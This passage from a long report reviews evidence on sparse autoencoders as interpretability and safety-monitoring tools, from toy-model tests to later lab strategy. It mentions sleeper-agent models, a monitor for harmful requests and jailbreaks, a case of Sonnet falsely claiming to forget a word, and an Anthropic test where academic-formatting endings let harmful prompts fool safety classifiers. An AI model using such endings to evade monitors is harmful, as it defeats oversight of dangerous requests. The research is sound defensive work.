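p₁₂ × 0.59λ > p₃ × (1 − λ)

where p₁₂ is how often the first two features occur together and p₃ is how often the third one occurs. With λ = 0.5, the pair has to be only about 1.7 times as common as the rare feature. The SAE would then have a latent for something that is not a single feature, and none for something that is.

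A larger dictionary has room for the rare feature, but the SAE may not use the room that way. If the two common features occur together in varying proportions, it can add a latent for each typical mixture instead. Till thought this could explain feature splitting. Anthropic's one-layer model had many latents for the word "the" in different contexts, such as mathematics and physics, and larger dictionaries divided them further. Anthropic had suggested that larger dictionaries were approaching the model's true, very fine-grained features. On Till's reading, the model has one feature for "the" and others for each subject, and the SAE keeps adding combinations of them. Splitting fits both explanations, so researchers could not use it to tell how many of the 12 million living latents in Sonnet's largest dictionary were single features.

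Researchers can test this properly only where they know the true features. In March 2024, Anders, Neo and colleagues built such a case in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. Each input in their artificial data can be pictured as a coloured shape, either red or blue and either a circle or a square. A tiny network stored these four features in two dimensions, and the researchers trained SAEs on its activations. The latents mostly represented combinations such as "red circle" rather than "red" or "circle". Changing the learning rate and the strength of the sparsity penalty a hundredfold did not reliably fix this.

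If colours and shapes always occur together, "red circle" is arguably a natural unit. Anders and colleagues therefore changed the data so that 75% of the inputs had only a colour or only a shape. The SAEs found the true features more often, but many still learned combinations. They also tried Till's suggestion of penalising latents that point in similar directions. This didn't help, because the four combinations are spread out just as evenly as the four true features.

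Some of these experiments also show that a lower loss doesn't always mean better latents. With certain settings, one training run found true features and another found combinations of features, but the second run had the lower loss. A lab that selected the SAE with the lowest loss would therefore have kept the one that found combinations.

Anders and colleagues warned that their set-up was unusual. Two colours and two shapes give four features and four combinations. Ten of each would give 20 features and 100 combinations, so each combination would be much rarer than its parts. They expected SAEs to find the true features in such cases. Real text probably contains both situations, since some concepts combine freely and others almost always appear together.

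Robert Aizi tested an SAE on a small language model trained on Othello games, in work that Templeton and colleagues also cite. This is a useful middle case because linear probes had already shown that such a model represents the state of the board as directions. The SAE had good latents for only nine of 180 features describing the board. When Aizi tried earlier layers, the number rose to as many as 30.

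The result doesn't show that SAEs fail in general. Aizi's game model may have been poorly trained, and it may use other concepts more than the state of individual squares. An SAE might also represent a square through several latents together, which a search for single latents would miss. Still, an SAE trained without labels had mostly failed to recover the board state that probes had found using labelled examples.

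Anthropic did have some evidence that SAE latents were not arbitrary. In 2023, SAEs trained on two separately trained versions of a small transformer found closely matching latents for Arabic script. On Sonnet, changing a latent usually changed the output in the expected way. But neither result rules out latents that combine several concepts. Two SAEs with the same penalty and similar data would tend to learn the same combinations, and steering with a "red circle" latent would presumably make a model talk about red circles.

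OpenAI's TopK design has no L1 penalty, but it may have a similar problem. Each token can use only k latents, so a latent that covers two features leaves room for another latent. No test available in mid-2024 had settled whether this happens in GPT-4.

Templeton and colleagues accepted that the theory behind their work was not yet well tested, and that some features might need more than one dimension. They said this could affect safety research. For example, some of their results might change if an SAE divided concepts about AI or dishonesty differently, though they had seen no evidence of this.

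### Do latents beat simpler tools?

A simpler way to steer a model is to collect a few texts that contain a concept and a few that do not, and then subtract the average activations:

v = average(with the concept) − average(without it)

Adding a multiple of the vector v to the residual stream pushes the model towards the concept without an SAE. Templeton and colleagues compared this method with latents in seven cases. They used one or two examples of each kind, usually the ones they had used to find the latent, and took the activations on the last token.

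| Concept | Steering with the latent | Steering with the difference vector |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | Worked | Worked about as well |
| Agreement | Worked | Worked about as well |
| Secrecy | Worked | Did not work |
| Sycophancy | Worked | Did not work |
| Code errors | Worked | Did not work |
| Self-improving AI | Worked | Did not work |
| Making methamphetamine | Worked | Did not work |

The team also looked at the texts that most activated each difference vector and could not interpret any of the vectors from them.

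Five wins and two ties is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers chose only cases in which steering with a latent had already worked. This excluded any concept for which the difference vector worked and the latent failed. The team also adjusted the strength of each vector by hand and judged the results by eye, without a benchmark or a systematic search. One or two examples is very little data for a method that averages over examples, because the vector will include accidental differences between the texts. Templeton and colleagues said that with more examples, other methods might do as well as latents or better.

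The comparison does support the narrower claim that a latent may be the better tool when a lab already has a dictionary and only one or two examples of a concept. This advantage does not apply when finding the latent takes a labelled dataset, because the lab could use the same data to train an ordinary probe. To find Sonnet's latent for unsafe code, for example, the team trained a linear classifier on the latents using a small labelled dataset of secure and vulnerable programs.

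Other Anthropic researchers had already used linear probes, a simpler tool than SAEs, to predict harmful behaviour in "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. SAEs had no comparable detection result, and Templeton and colleagues had left such models for later work. OpenAI's test of 61 known concepts did not compare SAE latents with a probe that could use the whole residual stream.

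Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, made the lack of strong comparisons his main criticism. On 5 May 2024, about two weeks before the Sonnet paper, he published ten predictions about what it would contain. The Manifold prediction market page *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* lists them with his probabilities. The final column gives his verdict from the day the paper came out.

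| Prediction | Probability | In the paper? |
|---|---|---|
| People judge whether the inputs that activate a latent look coherent | 99% | Yes |
| Steering with hand-picked latents | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that the SAE's training data contained, competitively with other methods | 25% | No |
| Fine-tuning a model through its SAE, with better results than standard methods | 20% | No |
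| Removing unforeseen harmful abilities by running the model through its SAE | 20% | No |
| Detecting anomalies, such as jailbreaks, from high reconstruction error | 15% | No |
| Training a model to withstand disturbances to its latents | 10% | No |
| Finding and fixing a flaw that the SAE's training data did not contain | 5% | No |
| Making arbitrary edits, not chosen by looking at latents first | 5% | No |

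Casper gave the paper 1 − p points for each thing it did and −p points for each thing it did not, where p was the probability he had given it. The three successes add up to 0.26 and the seven failures to −1.00, for a total of −0.74. The total is negative because his probabilities implied an average of 3.74 successes and the paper had three.

This score is weak evidence that the paper fell short. If the ten outcomes were independent, this exact result had about a one in four chance under Casper's own probabilities, making it the most likely combination. The list of outcomes is more informative than the score. The three things Anthropic did had all appeared in earlier interpretability research, and most of the seven it did not do would have shown that SAEs were useful for a practical task.

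Casper also said that a fair test of editing would fix a list of changes in advance, use the SAE to make them, and compare the results with other editing methods. Anthropic had instead found promising latents and then shown what they could do. Casper did not think SAE research was misguided, and he pointed to work by Samuel Marks and colleagues, who had used an SAE to remove an unintended signal from a classifier without labels distinguishing it from the intended one. But he was starting to suspect that Anthropic's interpretability work was partly "safety washing", and he blamed the company's publicity for a public belief that researchers had solved the problem. That charge fits the publicity better than the paper, which said plainly that nobody had shown any of its latents to be useful for safety.

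### The case for scaling first

Anthropic went ahead because nobody knew whether SAEs would work on a large model at all. If the method had failed on Sonnet, better tests on a one-layer transformer would have had little value for safety. Some of Casper's critics accepted this argument. One replied that independent researchers could run many of the missing experiments themselves, but not the scaling experiment. Even Aizi, whose Othello test had gone badly for SAEs, listed the success on a production-scale model first in his notes on the paper.

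Labs also could not study every concept in small models. A one-layer transformer does not represent abstract concepts such as sycophancy or security flaws, so studying them requires a model that does.

The other argument was that an SAE can find things nobody thought to label, such as the internal-conflict latent that was active before Sonnet falsely claimed to have forgotten a word. Templeton and colleagues also gave the example of Othello, where researchers had first trained probes for black and white stones instead of "mine" and "yours". Training an SAE doesn't require researchers to choose such labels in advance. This is a real advantage over probes, but a limited one, since Aizi's SAE for the same game still missed most of the board.

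These arguments justify the scaling experiment but do not explain the shortage of other tests. Gurnee, Aizi, and Anders et al. all used small models and needed far less compute than the labs were using. Once the dictionaries existed, stronger comparisons with probes and steering vectors would also have taken little compute. Only Anthropic and OpenAI could run those comparisons on Sonnet and GPT-4.

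## What did later tests find?

Tests run after mid-2024 were mostly unfavorable to SAEs. When researchers already knew what they wanted to detect or change, linear probes and prompts usually did better and took less work. SAEs were more useful for noticing things that nobody had thought to look for. Only Anthropic could test the SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, and most of the other evidence comes from Gemma Scope and similar SAEs on open models.

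| Question | Answer so far | Main models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Reconstructions lose information that matters for some tasks. | Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Sonnet |
| Completeness and sensitivity | Latents can miss cases that their descriptions cover, and larger dictionaries can make this worse. | Gemma 2 |
| Objective | A lower loss does not reliably bring better latents. | Gemma 2, artificial data |
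| Reality | Unsettled, because the standard tests barely separate trained SAEs from partly random ones. | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3 8B |
| Usefulness | SAEs rarely beat simpler methods at detection or steering, but can help with discovery. | Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemma 2 9B |

### Steering Claude 3 Sonnet away from bias

In October 2024, Anthropic measured the effects of steering, which its May paper had shown through hand-picked examples. It chose 29 latents about social bias and political views from its largest Sonnet dictionary and steered the model with each one at nine strengths between −20 and 20. The team measured damage to the model with two knowledge tests, MMLU and the medical PubMedQA. For the intended effects, it used BBQ, a set of questions that tests for nine kinds of social bias, and multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration.

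Steering did little damage for all 29 latents at strengths between −5 and 5, but knowledge scores fell sharply outside that range. Within the range, many latents had the expected effect. Turning up a latent for opposition to abortion increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, and turning up one for left-wing ideologies reduced such answers by 47%.

But the same latents also changed answers on other subjects. The abortion latent increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a latent about immigration increased them by only 3.9%. A latent that fired on discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. Anthropic had labelled the latents by the text that activated them, and it concluded that this text does not reliably predict how turning up a latent will change the model's output.

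The best result came from a latent for multiple perspectives and balance. Steering with it at a strength of 5 lowered the overall bias score by about 3% and the age bias score by 17%, with no loss of accuracy on BBQ. But in a preliminary comparison, prompts about abortion and immigration had effects about as strong and well targeted as steering. The team did not test steering vectors built from labelled examples, so it did not extend the May paper's comparison, which covered only seven cases.

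Anthropic's steering test is the most direct evidence about the 2024 dictionaries, because it used one of them on the production model that dictionary was trained on. The test covered only 29 latents out of millions, and Anthropic steered the user's question as well as the model's answer, which may have caused some of the side effects. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues reported a similar trade-off between steering and general performance on a small open model in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024).

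### Detecting dangerous requests

Anthropic published a second test that month. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize harmful prompts about biological weapons. Some classifiers used SAE latents and others used the model's raw activations. The Sonnet SAE in this test had a million latents and was trained on data that included extra biology text, so it was not one of the three dictionaries from May.

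A prompt has many tokens, but a classifier takes one set of numbers for the whole prompt. The team used either the values at the last token or each number's highest value anywhere in the prompt (max-pooling). With max-pooling, latents did as well as raw activations or slightly better on artificial prompts. Raw activations did slightly better on a dataset labelled "human".

Latents had their clearest advantage on prompts the team had rewritten in other languages and in base64. On these prompts, classifiers using latents had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for those using raw activations. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Bricken and colleagues presented the work as preliminary and still called raw activations a strong baseline that might be preferable when accuracy matters most.

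Other researchers then disputed the baseline. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, pointed out that max-pooling suits latents but not raw activations, because a single entry of an activation vector usually has no meaning of its own. They built a stronger probe that learns which tokens to pay attention to:

score = Σₜ wₜ (xₜ · v), with wₜ = softmax(xₜ · q)

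Here xₜ is the activation vector at token t, the learned vector q sets how much weight each token gets, and the learned vector v detects the concept. Max-pooled SAE probes beat an ordinary last-token probe on 19.6% of randomly selected datasets. When the researchers could also choose the token-weighting probe, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. Most of the SAE probes' apparent gain therefore came from using more tokens, which an ordinary probe can also do.

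The main experiment covered 113 yes-or-no datasets, on topics from headlines and grammar to the sports that athletes play. For each SAE probe, the researchers chose the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes and trained a simple classifier on them. The alternatives were five standard methods applied to the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B. For each dataset, the researchers used validation data to pick the best method, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, then compared the two choices on new data. This comparison measures what an SAE adds to the standard methods.

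Including SAE probes among the options did not improve results on average. With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help more under difficult conditions, since a probe that uses a few meaningful latents should overfit less. They tested as few as two training examples and very unequal classes, and found no average improvement. In direct comparisons, SAE probes also did worse than logistic regression when up to half the labels were wrong, and often when the test inputs differed from the training inputs. The core results were similar on Llama 3.1 8B.

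In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test much closer to a real safety use. They trained probes on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to detect whether a user wanted something harmful. The training set had 4,046 prompts. The harder test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks the probes had not seen. It also included harmless requests that looked dangerous, such as asking the model to repeat harmful-looking text in capital letters.

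An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, with an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on a harder test with new jailbreaks. No single SAE latent separated even the training examples well. A probe using about 20 latents did well on familiar data but clearly worse on the new jailbreaks, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

The team suspected that its SAEs were at a disadvantage because, like Sonnet's dictionaries, they had not been trained on real conversations. Fine-tuning the SAEs on conversations and retraining them from scratch both helped, but closed only about half the gap.

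Smith and colleagues were later unsure whether even a perfect SAE should have beaten the linear probe. "Harmful intent" may be a fuzzy human category that no small set of the model's concepts captures. In that case, a probe limited to a few latents would fail even if every latent were correct, and its failure would be evidence about sparse classifiers more than about SAEs. But the linear probe generalized almost perfectly, so the activations contain a direction that tracks harmful intent very well. A lab that wants a monitor needs that direction, whether or not it corresponds to a single concept in the model, and the SAE did not provide it.

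### Steering compared with a prompt

The best-known outside test of steering is AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in January 2025. A model has to follow an ordinary instruction while working a given concept into its answer. A language model then gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The final score is their harmonic mean:

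score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with part scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, but a 0 on any part makes the overall score 0. A method therefore cannot score well by forcing the concept into nonsensical text.

The first two SAE rows in the table below come from *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, a reply by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025). The remaining rows are AxBench's results for the same chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

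| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, keeping only those with a strong effect on output | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| SAE latents, all of them, in the reply's repeat of the test | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1, a steering direction learned from examples | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
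| Prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

In AxBench, SAE latents scored lower than a simple method that takes the difference between average activations. The simple method had mostly lost to latents in Anthropic's small comparison on Sonnet, but AxBench used a proper dataset for each concept instead of one or two examples.

Arad and colleagues argued that AxBench had used the wrong latents. Researchers usually choose a latent by reading the text that activates it, but some latents mainly respond to input while others mainly affect output. For example, one latent in a Gemma model activated on the word "primary". Turning it up did nothing at low strengths and eventually made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". By contrast, turning up a latent for hair produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

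Their test for the second kind takes one run of the model. They calculate from a latent's direction which words it should promote. Then they turn up the latent on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and measure how much more probable the best of those words becomes. In the models they studied, latents with strong output effects were mostly in the last third of the layers. Anthropic had trained its Sonnet dictionaries on activations from the middle of the model, and that placement could be one reason it often had to turn latents up far beyond their natural range.

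With latents chosen this way, the SAE score at layer 20 was nearly three times the one AxBench published, but that comparison overstates the effect of selection. The reply's own score without selection was 0.293, so selection raised the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. Selection also drops concepts whose latents work badly, while the other methods' scores cover all the concepts, so the SAE's average makes it look more useful for steering across the full list than it is.

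In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) gave the latents better labels. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic. They matched each tag with the latent whose activity best predicted it, kept the best matches, and found a separate steering strength for each. On several of the sites, SAE steering did about as well as LoRA had done in AxBench, though still worse than prompting. Poor labels therefore explain much of the original AxBench result. But this method needs a labelled dataset, and the main attraction of SAEs was that they didn't need one.

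Jørgensen and Hansen noted that prompting is a demanding standard because developers train chat models to follow prompts. They described steering as "controlled damage" and thought it more useful for checking what a latent means than for running a product. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not the best set for steering it, and that including related latents that had split off from the same concept could help. These replies make a good case that AxBench underestimated SAEs, but none makes SAE steering as effective as prompting.

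### Cases that latents miss

Anthropic could not measure sensitivity in 2024. Later researchers found a specific way in which sensitivity fails, called feature absorption. Suppose every word beginning with S adds one direction to the activation vector, and the word "short" adds a second direction at right angles to it. The natural description of "short" uses two latents, one for each direction. But the SAE can tilt the "short" latent to cover both directions and keep the "begins with S" latent off for that word. The reconstruction is just as good and uses one active latent instead of two.

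Training therefore favors gaps in the SAE's general latents. Someone reading the examples would still describe the first latent as "begins with S", because it fires on most such words and on few others. Absorption can happen even when the dictionary is large enough for every feature, unlike the combined latents that Till described.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested Gemma Scope with the first letters of words, where the right answer is always known. They first looked for letters that the SAE had split among several latents. Using two latents instead of one made detection much better for L but made little difference for N. They then found that absorption occurred more often in wider and sparser SAEs. The labs had added latents to find rarer concepts, and this evidence suggests that doing so can make the latents for common concepts less reliable.

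Kantamneni and colleagues also found a Gemma Scope latent whose description omitted its dependence on language. The latent, described as firing on mentions of living rooms, identified English sentences containing the phrase with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations. When the researchers translated the phrase itself into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and did not fire on the French one.

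Anthropic's bridge latent worked in several languages, so the problem does not affect every latent. Gemma Scope's training text was probably mostly English, and more varied text might help. A lab would still have to test each latent it relied on, because a description based on the text that activates a latent cannot show what the latent misses.

Researchers have tried to fix absorption by changing how SAEs are trained. Smith and colleagues thought one recent design, the Matryoshka SAE, had made substantial progress with a fairly small change to the loss. The 2024 dictionaries predate that design.

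### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE probe can fail because the latents are hard to use or because the SAE has lost the information. Smith and colleagues separated these causes by training an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions. This probe could use any direction, so if it did worse than a probe trained on the real activations, the reconstruction must have lost information.

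On the training data, the probe on the original Gemma Scope SAE's reconstructions had an AUC only 0.0009 lower than the probe on real activations. On new datasets and jailbreaks, the gap was 0.048. On this new data, the probe on reconstructions ranked the harmful prompt below the harmless one in about one pair in 20, compared with no more than about one in 1,000 for the probe on real activations. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data narrowed the gap only to 0.039.

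Bricken and colleagues had seen a related effect on Sonnet. A classifier they trained only on the reconstruction error detected prompts about biological weapons roughly as well as classifiers trained on the latents or the full activations. They did not investigate further, but suggested that shrinkage might leave a little of each latent's direction in the error.

JumpReLU SAEs avoid shrinkage, so it can't explain the DeepMind result in the same way. Both results fit Engels and colleagues' earlier finding that Gemma uses information in the error. For a safety monitor, the loss can be serious even when the average effect on the model's predictions is small.

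### Whether a lower loss means better latents

Between October 2023 and December 2024, researchers published new SAE designs, most of which improved reconstruction at a given sparsity. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight of them, all trained on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 latents. Probes built on newer designs performed slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. In a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they wrote that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

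In one DeepMind example, a worse loss came with latents that were at least as good. The team wanted to remove the very frequent, hard-to-interpret latents from JumpReLU SAEs. The usual penalty counts only the average number of active latents, so one latent that fires on 20% of tokens adds as much to it as two that fire on 10% each. Smith and colleagues added a term based on the square of each latent's frequency. The squares total 0.04 for the single latent and 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 for the pair, so the new penalty is lower for the pair.

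The change removed most of the very frequent latents and made reconstruction slightly worse. Interpretability stayed about the same or improved when the team weighted latents by how often they fire. A lab that judged SAEs only by reconstruction and sparsity would have rejected the change.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs that reconstruct data well also find its true features, using artificial data whose features they knew. They built the data from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct L0. When every feature was equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of the three, BatchTopK, which limits the average number of active latents across a batch, found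 three of the 3,200.

OpenAI's TopK design did far better, recovering 99.9% of the features. The researchers thought its strict limit on every token left less room for alternative solutions. In a more realistic version with some features much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7 to 9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. The features that all four designs found were almost all common ones, as in Sonnet's dictionaries.

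The artificial test shows that Anthropic's dictionaries could explain the reported 65% of variance and still miss almost all of Sonnet's features. It doesn't show that they missed most of them, because a real model's features are neither random nor independent. The strong result for TopK is encouraging for GPT-4, though the simpler version of the test left out the rare features that made the task hard.

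### Trained dictionaries against partly random ones

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers have to judge its latents indirectly. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the usual measures could tell a trained SAE from one with random parts. They trained three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** The latents' directions stay at their random starting values, and training can adjust only the encoder.
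- **Soft-frozen decoder:** The directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.
- **Frozen encoder:** The patterns that the latents detect stay random, and training adjusts the thresholds and the decoder.

The table gives results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The first row is for JumpReLU SAEs and the others are for BatchTopK SAEs. In the editing test, researchers swap latent values to change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language.

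| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.88 | High | About 30% of latents above 0.7 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.70 | Similar | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 to 0.74 | Up to 0.78 | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.63 |

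The third row especially weakens the common argument that finding latents for familiar concepts shows that training worked. A latent with a random direction can detect a familiar concept as well as a fully trained one, probably because a search through 73,728 latents will nearly always find one that fits. OpenAI's test of 61 known concepts had the same weakness.

The soft-frozen SAEs were the closest matches across all the measures, but they are much less random than their name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction at right angles to it. Two random directions in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions usually have a similarity close to 0, so 0.6 reflects a large amount of learning. The encoder was also unconstrained. SAEs with fully frozen parts were clearly worse at reconstruction and editing.

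Training was also short, at 500 million tokens compared with at least 4 billion for Gemma Scope, and longer training might increase the gap. Korznikov and colleagues presented their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs. They make a convincing case that a high interpretability score, or a latent that matches a known concept, is weak evidence that the SAE has found a unit of the model.

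Three earlier studies they cite raise the same doubt in other ways. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs that differ only in their random starting point can learn different latents. Leask and colleagues concluded that SAEs do not find "canonical units of analysis", a single correct set of parts that every good dictionary should share. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs can produce interpretable latents even for transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing from text.

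These findings weaken two pieces of evidence from *Towards Monosemanticity*. The Arabic latent had a close match in a second model, but one match does not mean that most of a dictionary would reappear. The control with shuffled weights is still useful for abstract latents, since there is no reason to expect a random model to represent an error in code or a hidden backdoor, but it offers less support for the many simple latents in a large dictionary.

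A dictionary can be useful even if it is only one of several possible descriptions of a model, but enumerative safety requires a complete list of the model's own features. If another training run would produce a different list, a latent for deception could be missing only because of how the dictionary was initialized.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

Defenders of SAEs argue that detecting known concepts is the wrong test, because an SAE's advantage is finding things nobody thought to label. Smith and colleagues accepted much of this argument. They no longer expected SAEs to transform interpretability, but they still expected them to be useful for investigating strange behaviour in models.

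In an early version of the harmful-intent dataset, one of the best SAE latents for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones fired on question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could do well without detecting harm. The researchers corrected this and other formatting differences before making their comparison. The corrections also helped the linear probe, so its near-perfect score depended partly on work done with an SAE.

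Anthropic used such a finding to attack its own classifiers. Bricken and colleagues noticed a latent for academic formatting instructions that counted as evidence of harmlessness. They wrote three endings that activated it, such as a request for an abstract and keywords in italics, and added each to 300 harmful prompts. Almost all of the 900 prompts fooled both the classifier based on latents and the one based on raw activations. When the team looked for weaknesses in the raw activations instead, it found endings such as "Thanks so much for your help!", which had far less effect.

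This is one of the better results for SAEs, because it compares them with another method and the discovery had a practical use. But the comparison was weak, because the team searched for text that activated single entries of the activation vector, which usually have no clear meaning. It could have searched for text that scored highly on the whole probe.

Kantamneni and colleagues did try that approach. One of their datasets contained text by people and by ChatGPT, and a latent for punctuation could distinguish the two. The AI text usually ended in a full stop, while the human text more often ended in a space. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it, too, responded most to punctuation.

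Something similar happened with CoLA, a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A latent for ungrammatical text often disagreed with the official labels, many of which turned out to be wrong (25%, by the majority vote of three language models). An ordinary probe could also find mislabelled sentences, but the latent was considerably more accurate on them. The latent was learned from unlabelled text, so the mistakes in CoLA had not influenced it.

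An SAE is therefore often more convenient for discovery, because someone else may already have trained it and described its latents. It is sometimes also better, because it can separate several causes that a single probe would combine. But most of these discoveries were about flaws in datasets, so they are weaker evidence that an SAE would reveal an unknown goal or a hidden form of deception in a production model. Discovery was important for safety because it might reveal such things.

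### Do these results apply to Claude and GPT-4?

The Claude and GPT-4 dictionaries were far larger than the ones outsiders tested. Most outside experiments used between 16,384 and about a million latents. A larger dictionary can include rarer and more specific concepts, so one of Sonnet's latents might match harmful intent better than any in Gemma Scope, but nobody outside Anthropic can check this.

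Size alone does not seem to be a solution, though. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE width made little difference to probe performance, even at a million latents. Wider SAEs also had more absorption. The Claude and GPT-4 SAEs were also trained on larger models, which need more latents.

The exact scores from Gemma are a poor guide to any other model, but some conclusions are more likely to carry over than others. All three labs trained their autoencoders with a reward for using fewer latents, which causes absorption, so some absorption probably occurs in the Claude and GPT-4 dictionaries. The failure on French may not carry over, because Anthropic's training data resembled Sonnet's and its best-known latents worked across languages. Prompting seems likely to remain hard to beat, as Anthropic's small comparison on Sonnet agrees with the larger one on Gemma.

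The evidence is thinnest for GPT-4. OpenAI's TopK design did best on artificial data, but the researchers who tested steering and detection had no access to OpenAI's largest dictionary.

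## How did the labs' commitments change after 2024?

All three labs kept using SAEs after 2024, but none appears to have published a larger single-layer dictionary than those Anthropic and OpenAI trained that year. Google DeepMind cut back its research on SAE methods because of the test results, but later released a second, larger suite. Anthropic moved to dictionaries that span many layers, and in 2026 introduced a method that describes activations in words. OpenAI used a smaller dictionary to investigate misbehaving models and tried training models that are easier to interpret from the start.

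| Lab | What it kept | What it cut back or replaced | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | SAEs as one tool among several, and open suites for other researchers | Basic research on SAEs | Simpler methods did better on practical tasks |
| Anthropic | The search for interpretable latents, including with SAEs | Single-layer SAEs as the main way to study how a model computes | A list of concepts does not show how they interact |
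| OpenAI | SAEs for investigating misaligned models | No announced cutback, but sparse-weight models as a second approach | Ordinary models have too many connections to decipher |

### Google DeepMind's decision

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give basic SAE research lower priority. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals, such as detecting a deceptive model, they should already make some practical task easier. SAEs had done poorly in the team's own test on harmful requests. The team said this alone would not have changed its plans, but it also considered other groups' poor results in probing, steering and unlearning (removing knowledge from a model), and flaws such as feature absorption. The few tasks on which SAEs clearly beat simpler methods were mostly narrow, such as recognizing regular expressions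 (a notation for searching text).

No single failure was strong evidence against SAEs, because nobody knew which tasks suit them best. But the team thought that if SAEs were a big step forward, good uses should be easier to find, and it suspected that the field had over-invested in them. It planned instead to compare related models and to study models deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason before answering. It advised other SAE researchers to study the method's limitations and spend less effort on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error.

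Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disputed part of this reasoning. He thought the test on harmful requests showed more about sparse classifiers than about SAEs, a doubt that Smith and colleagues partly shared. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that all the evidence together had changed his mind. He also thought the wide gap between SAEs and linear probes was still evidence against SAEs.

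Marks saw more value in SAEs where no labelled data can isolate the behaviour that matters. For example, it may be hard to collect data that separates a model giving the answer it believes from one giving the answer it thinks a person believes. A probe cannot learn that distinction without suitable labels, but someone reading latents might find it. Another commenter doubted that such cases would be common if researchers put as much effort into data as into interpretability. Marks's own example was the classifier from which his team had removed an unintended gender signal, though he acknowledged that deleting gendered words also worked well there. He also agreed that people who had hoped for enumerative safety should lower their expectations of SAEs.

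By December 2025, the DeepMind team had dropped reverse-engineering whole networks as its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommended choosing a measurable task that stands in for a real safety problem, then trying the simplest methods first. The team also criticized its own 2024 work. Researchers had shown that SAEs did not break on frontier models and had found designs with lower reconstruction error, but the team did not know how lower error affected usefulness. It thought it would have learned much faster by testing SAEs on practical tasks from the start.

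### Gemma Scope 2

On 19 December 2025, the same team released Gemma Scope 2, a suite for Google's Gemma 3 models. It includes two kinds of dictionary that Anthropic had introduced: crosscoders, which use one set of latents for several layers, and cross-layer transcoders, which predict the MLP outputs of several layers.

| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models with SAEs on every layer | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | All five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270M to 27B |
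| Latents per SAE | 16,384 to about 1 million | 16,384 to about 1 million |
| Chat models | 9B only, using ordinary documents in a chat format | All sizes, using the models' replies to real prompts |
| Multi-layer dictionaries | None | Crosscoders for all sizes; cross-layer transcoders for 270M and 1B |
| Data stored | About 20 pebibytes | About 110 petabytes |
| Training compute | 6 to 7 × 10²² FLOP | Undisclosed |

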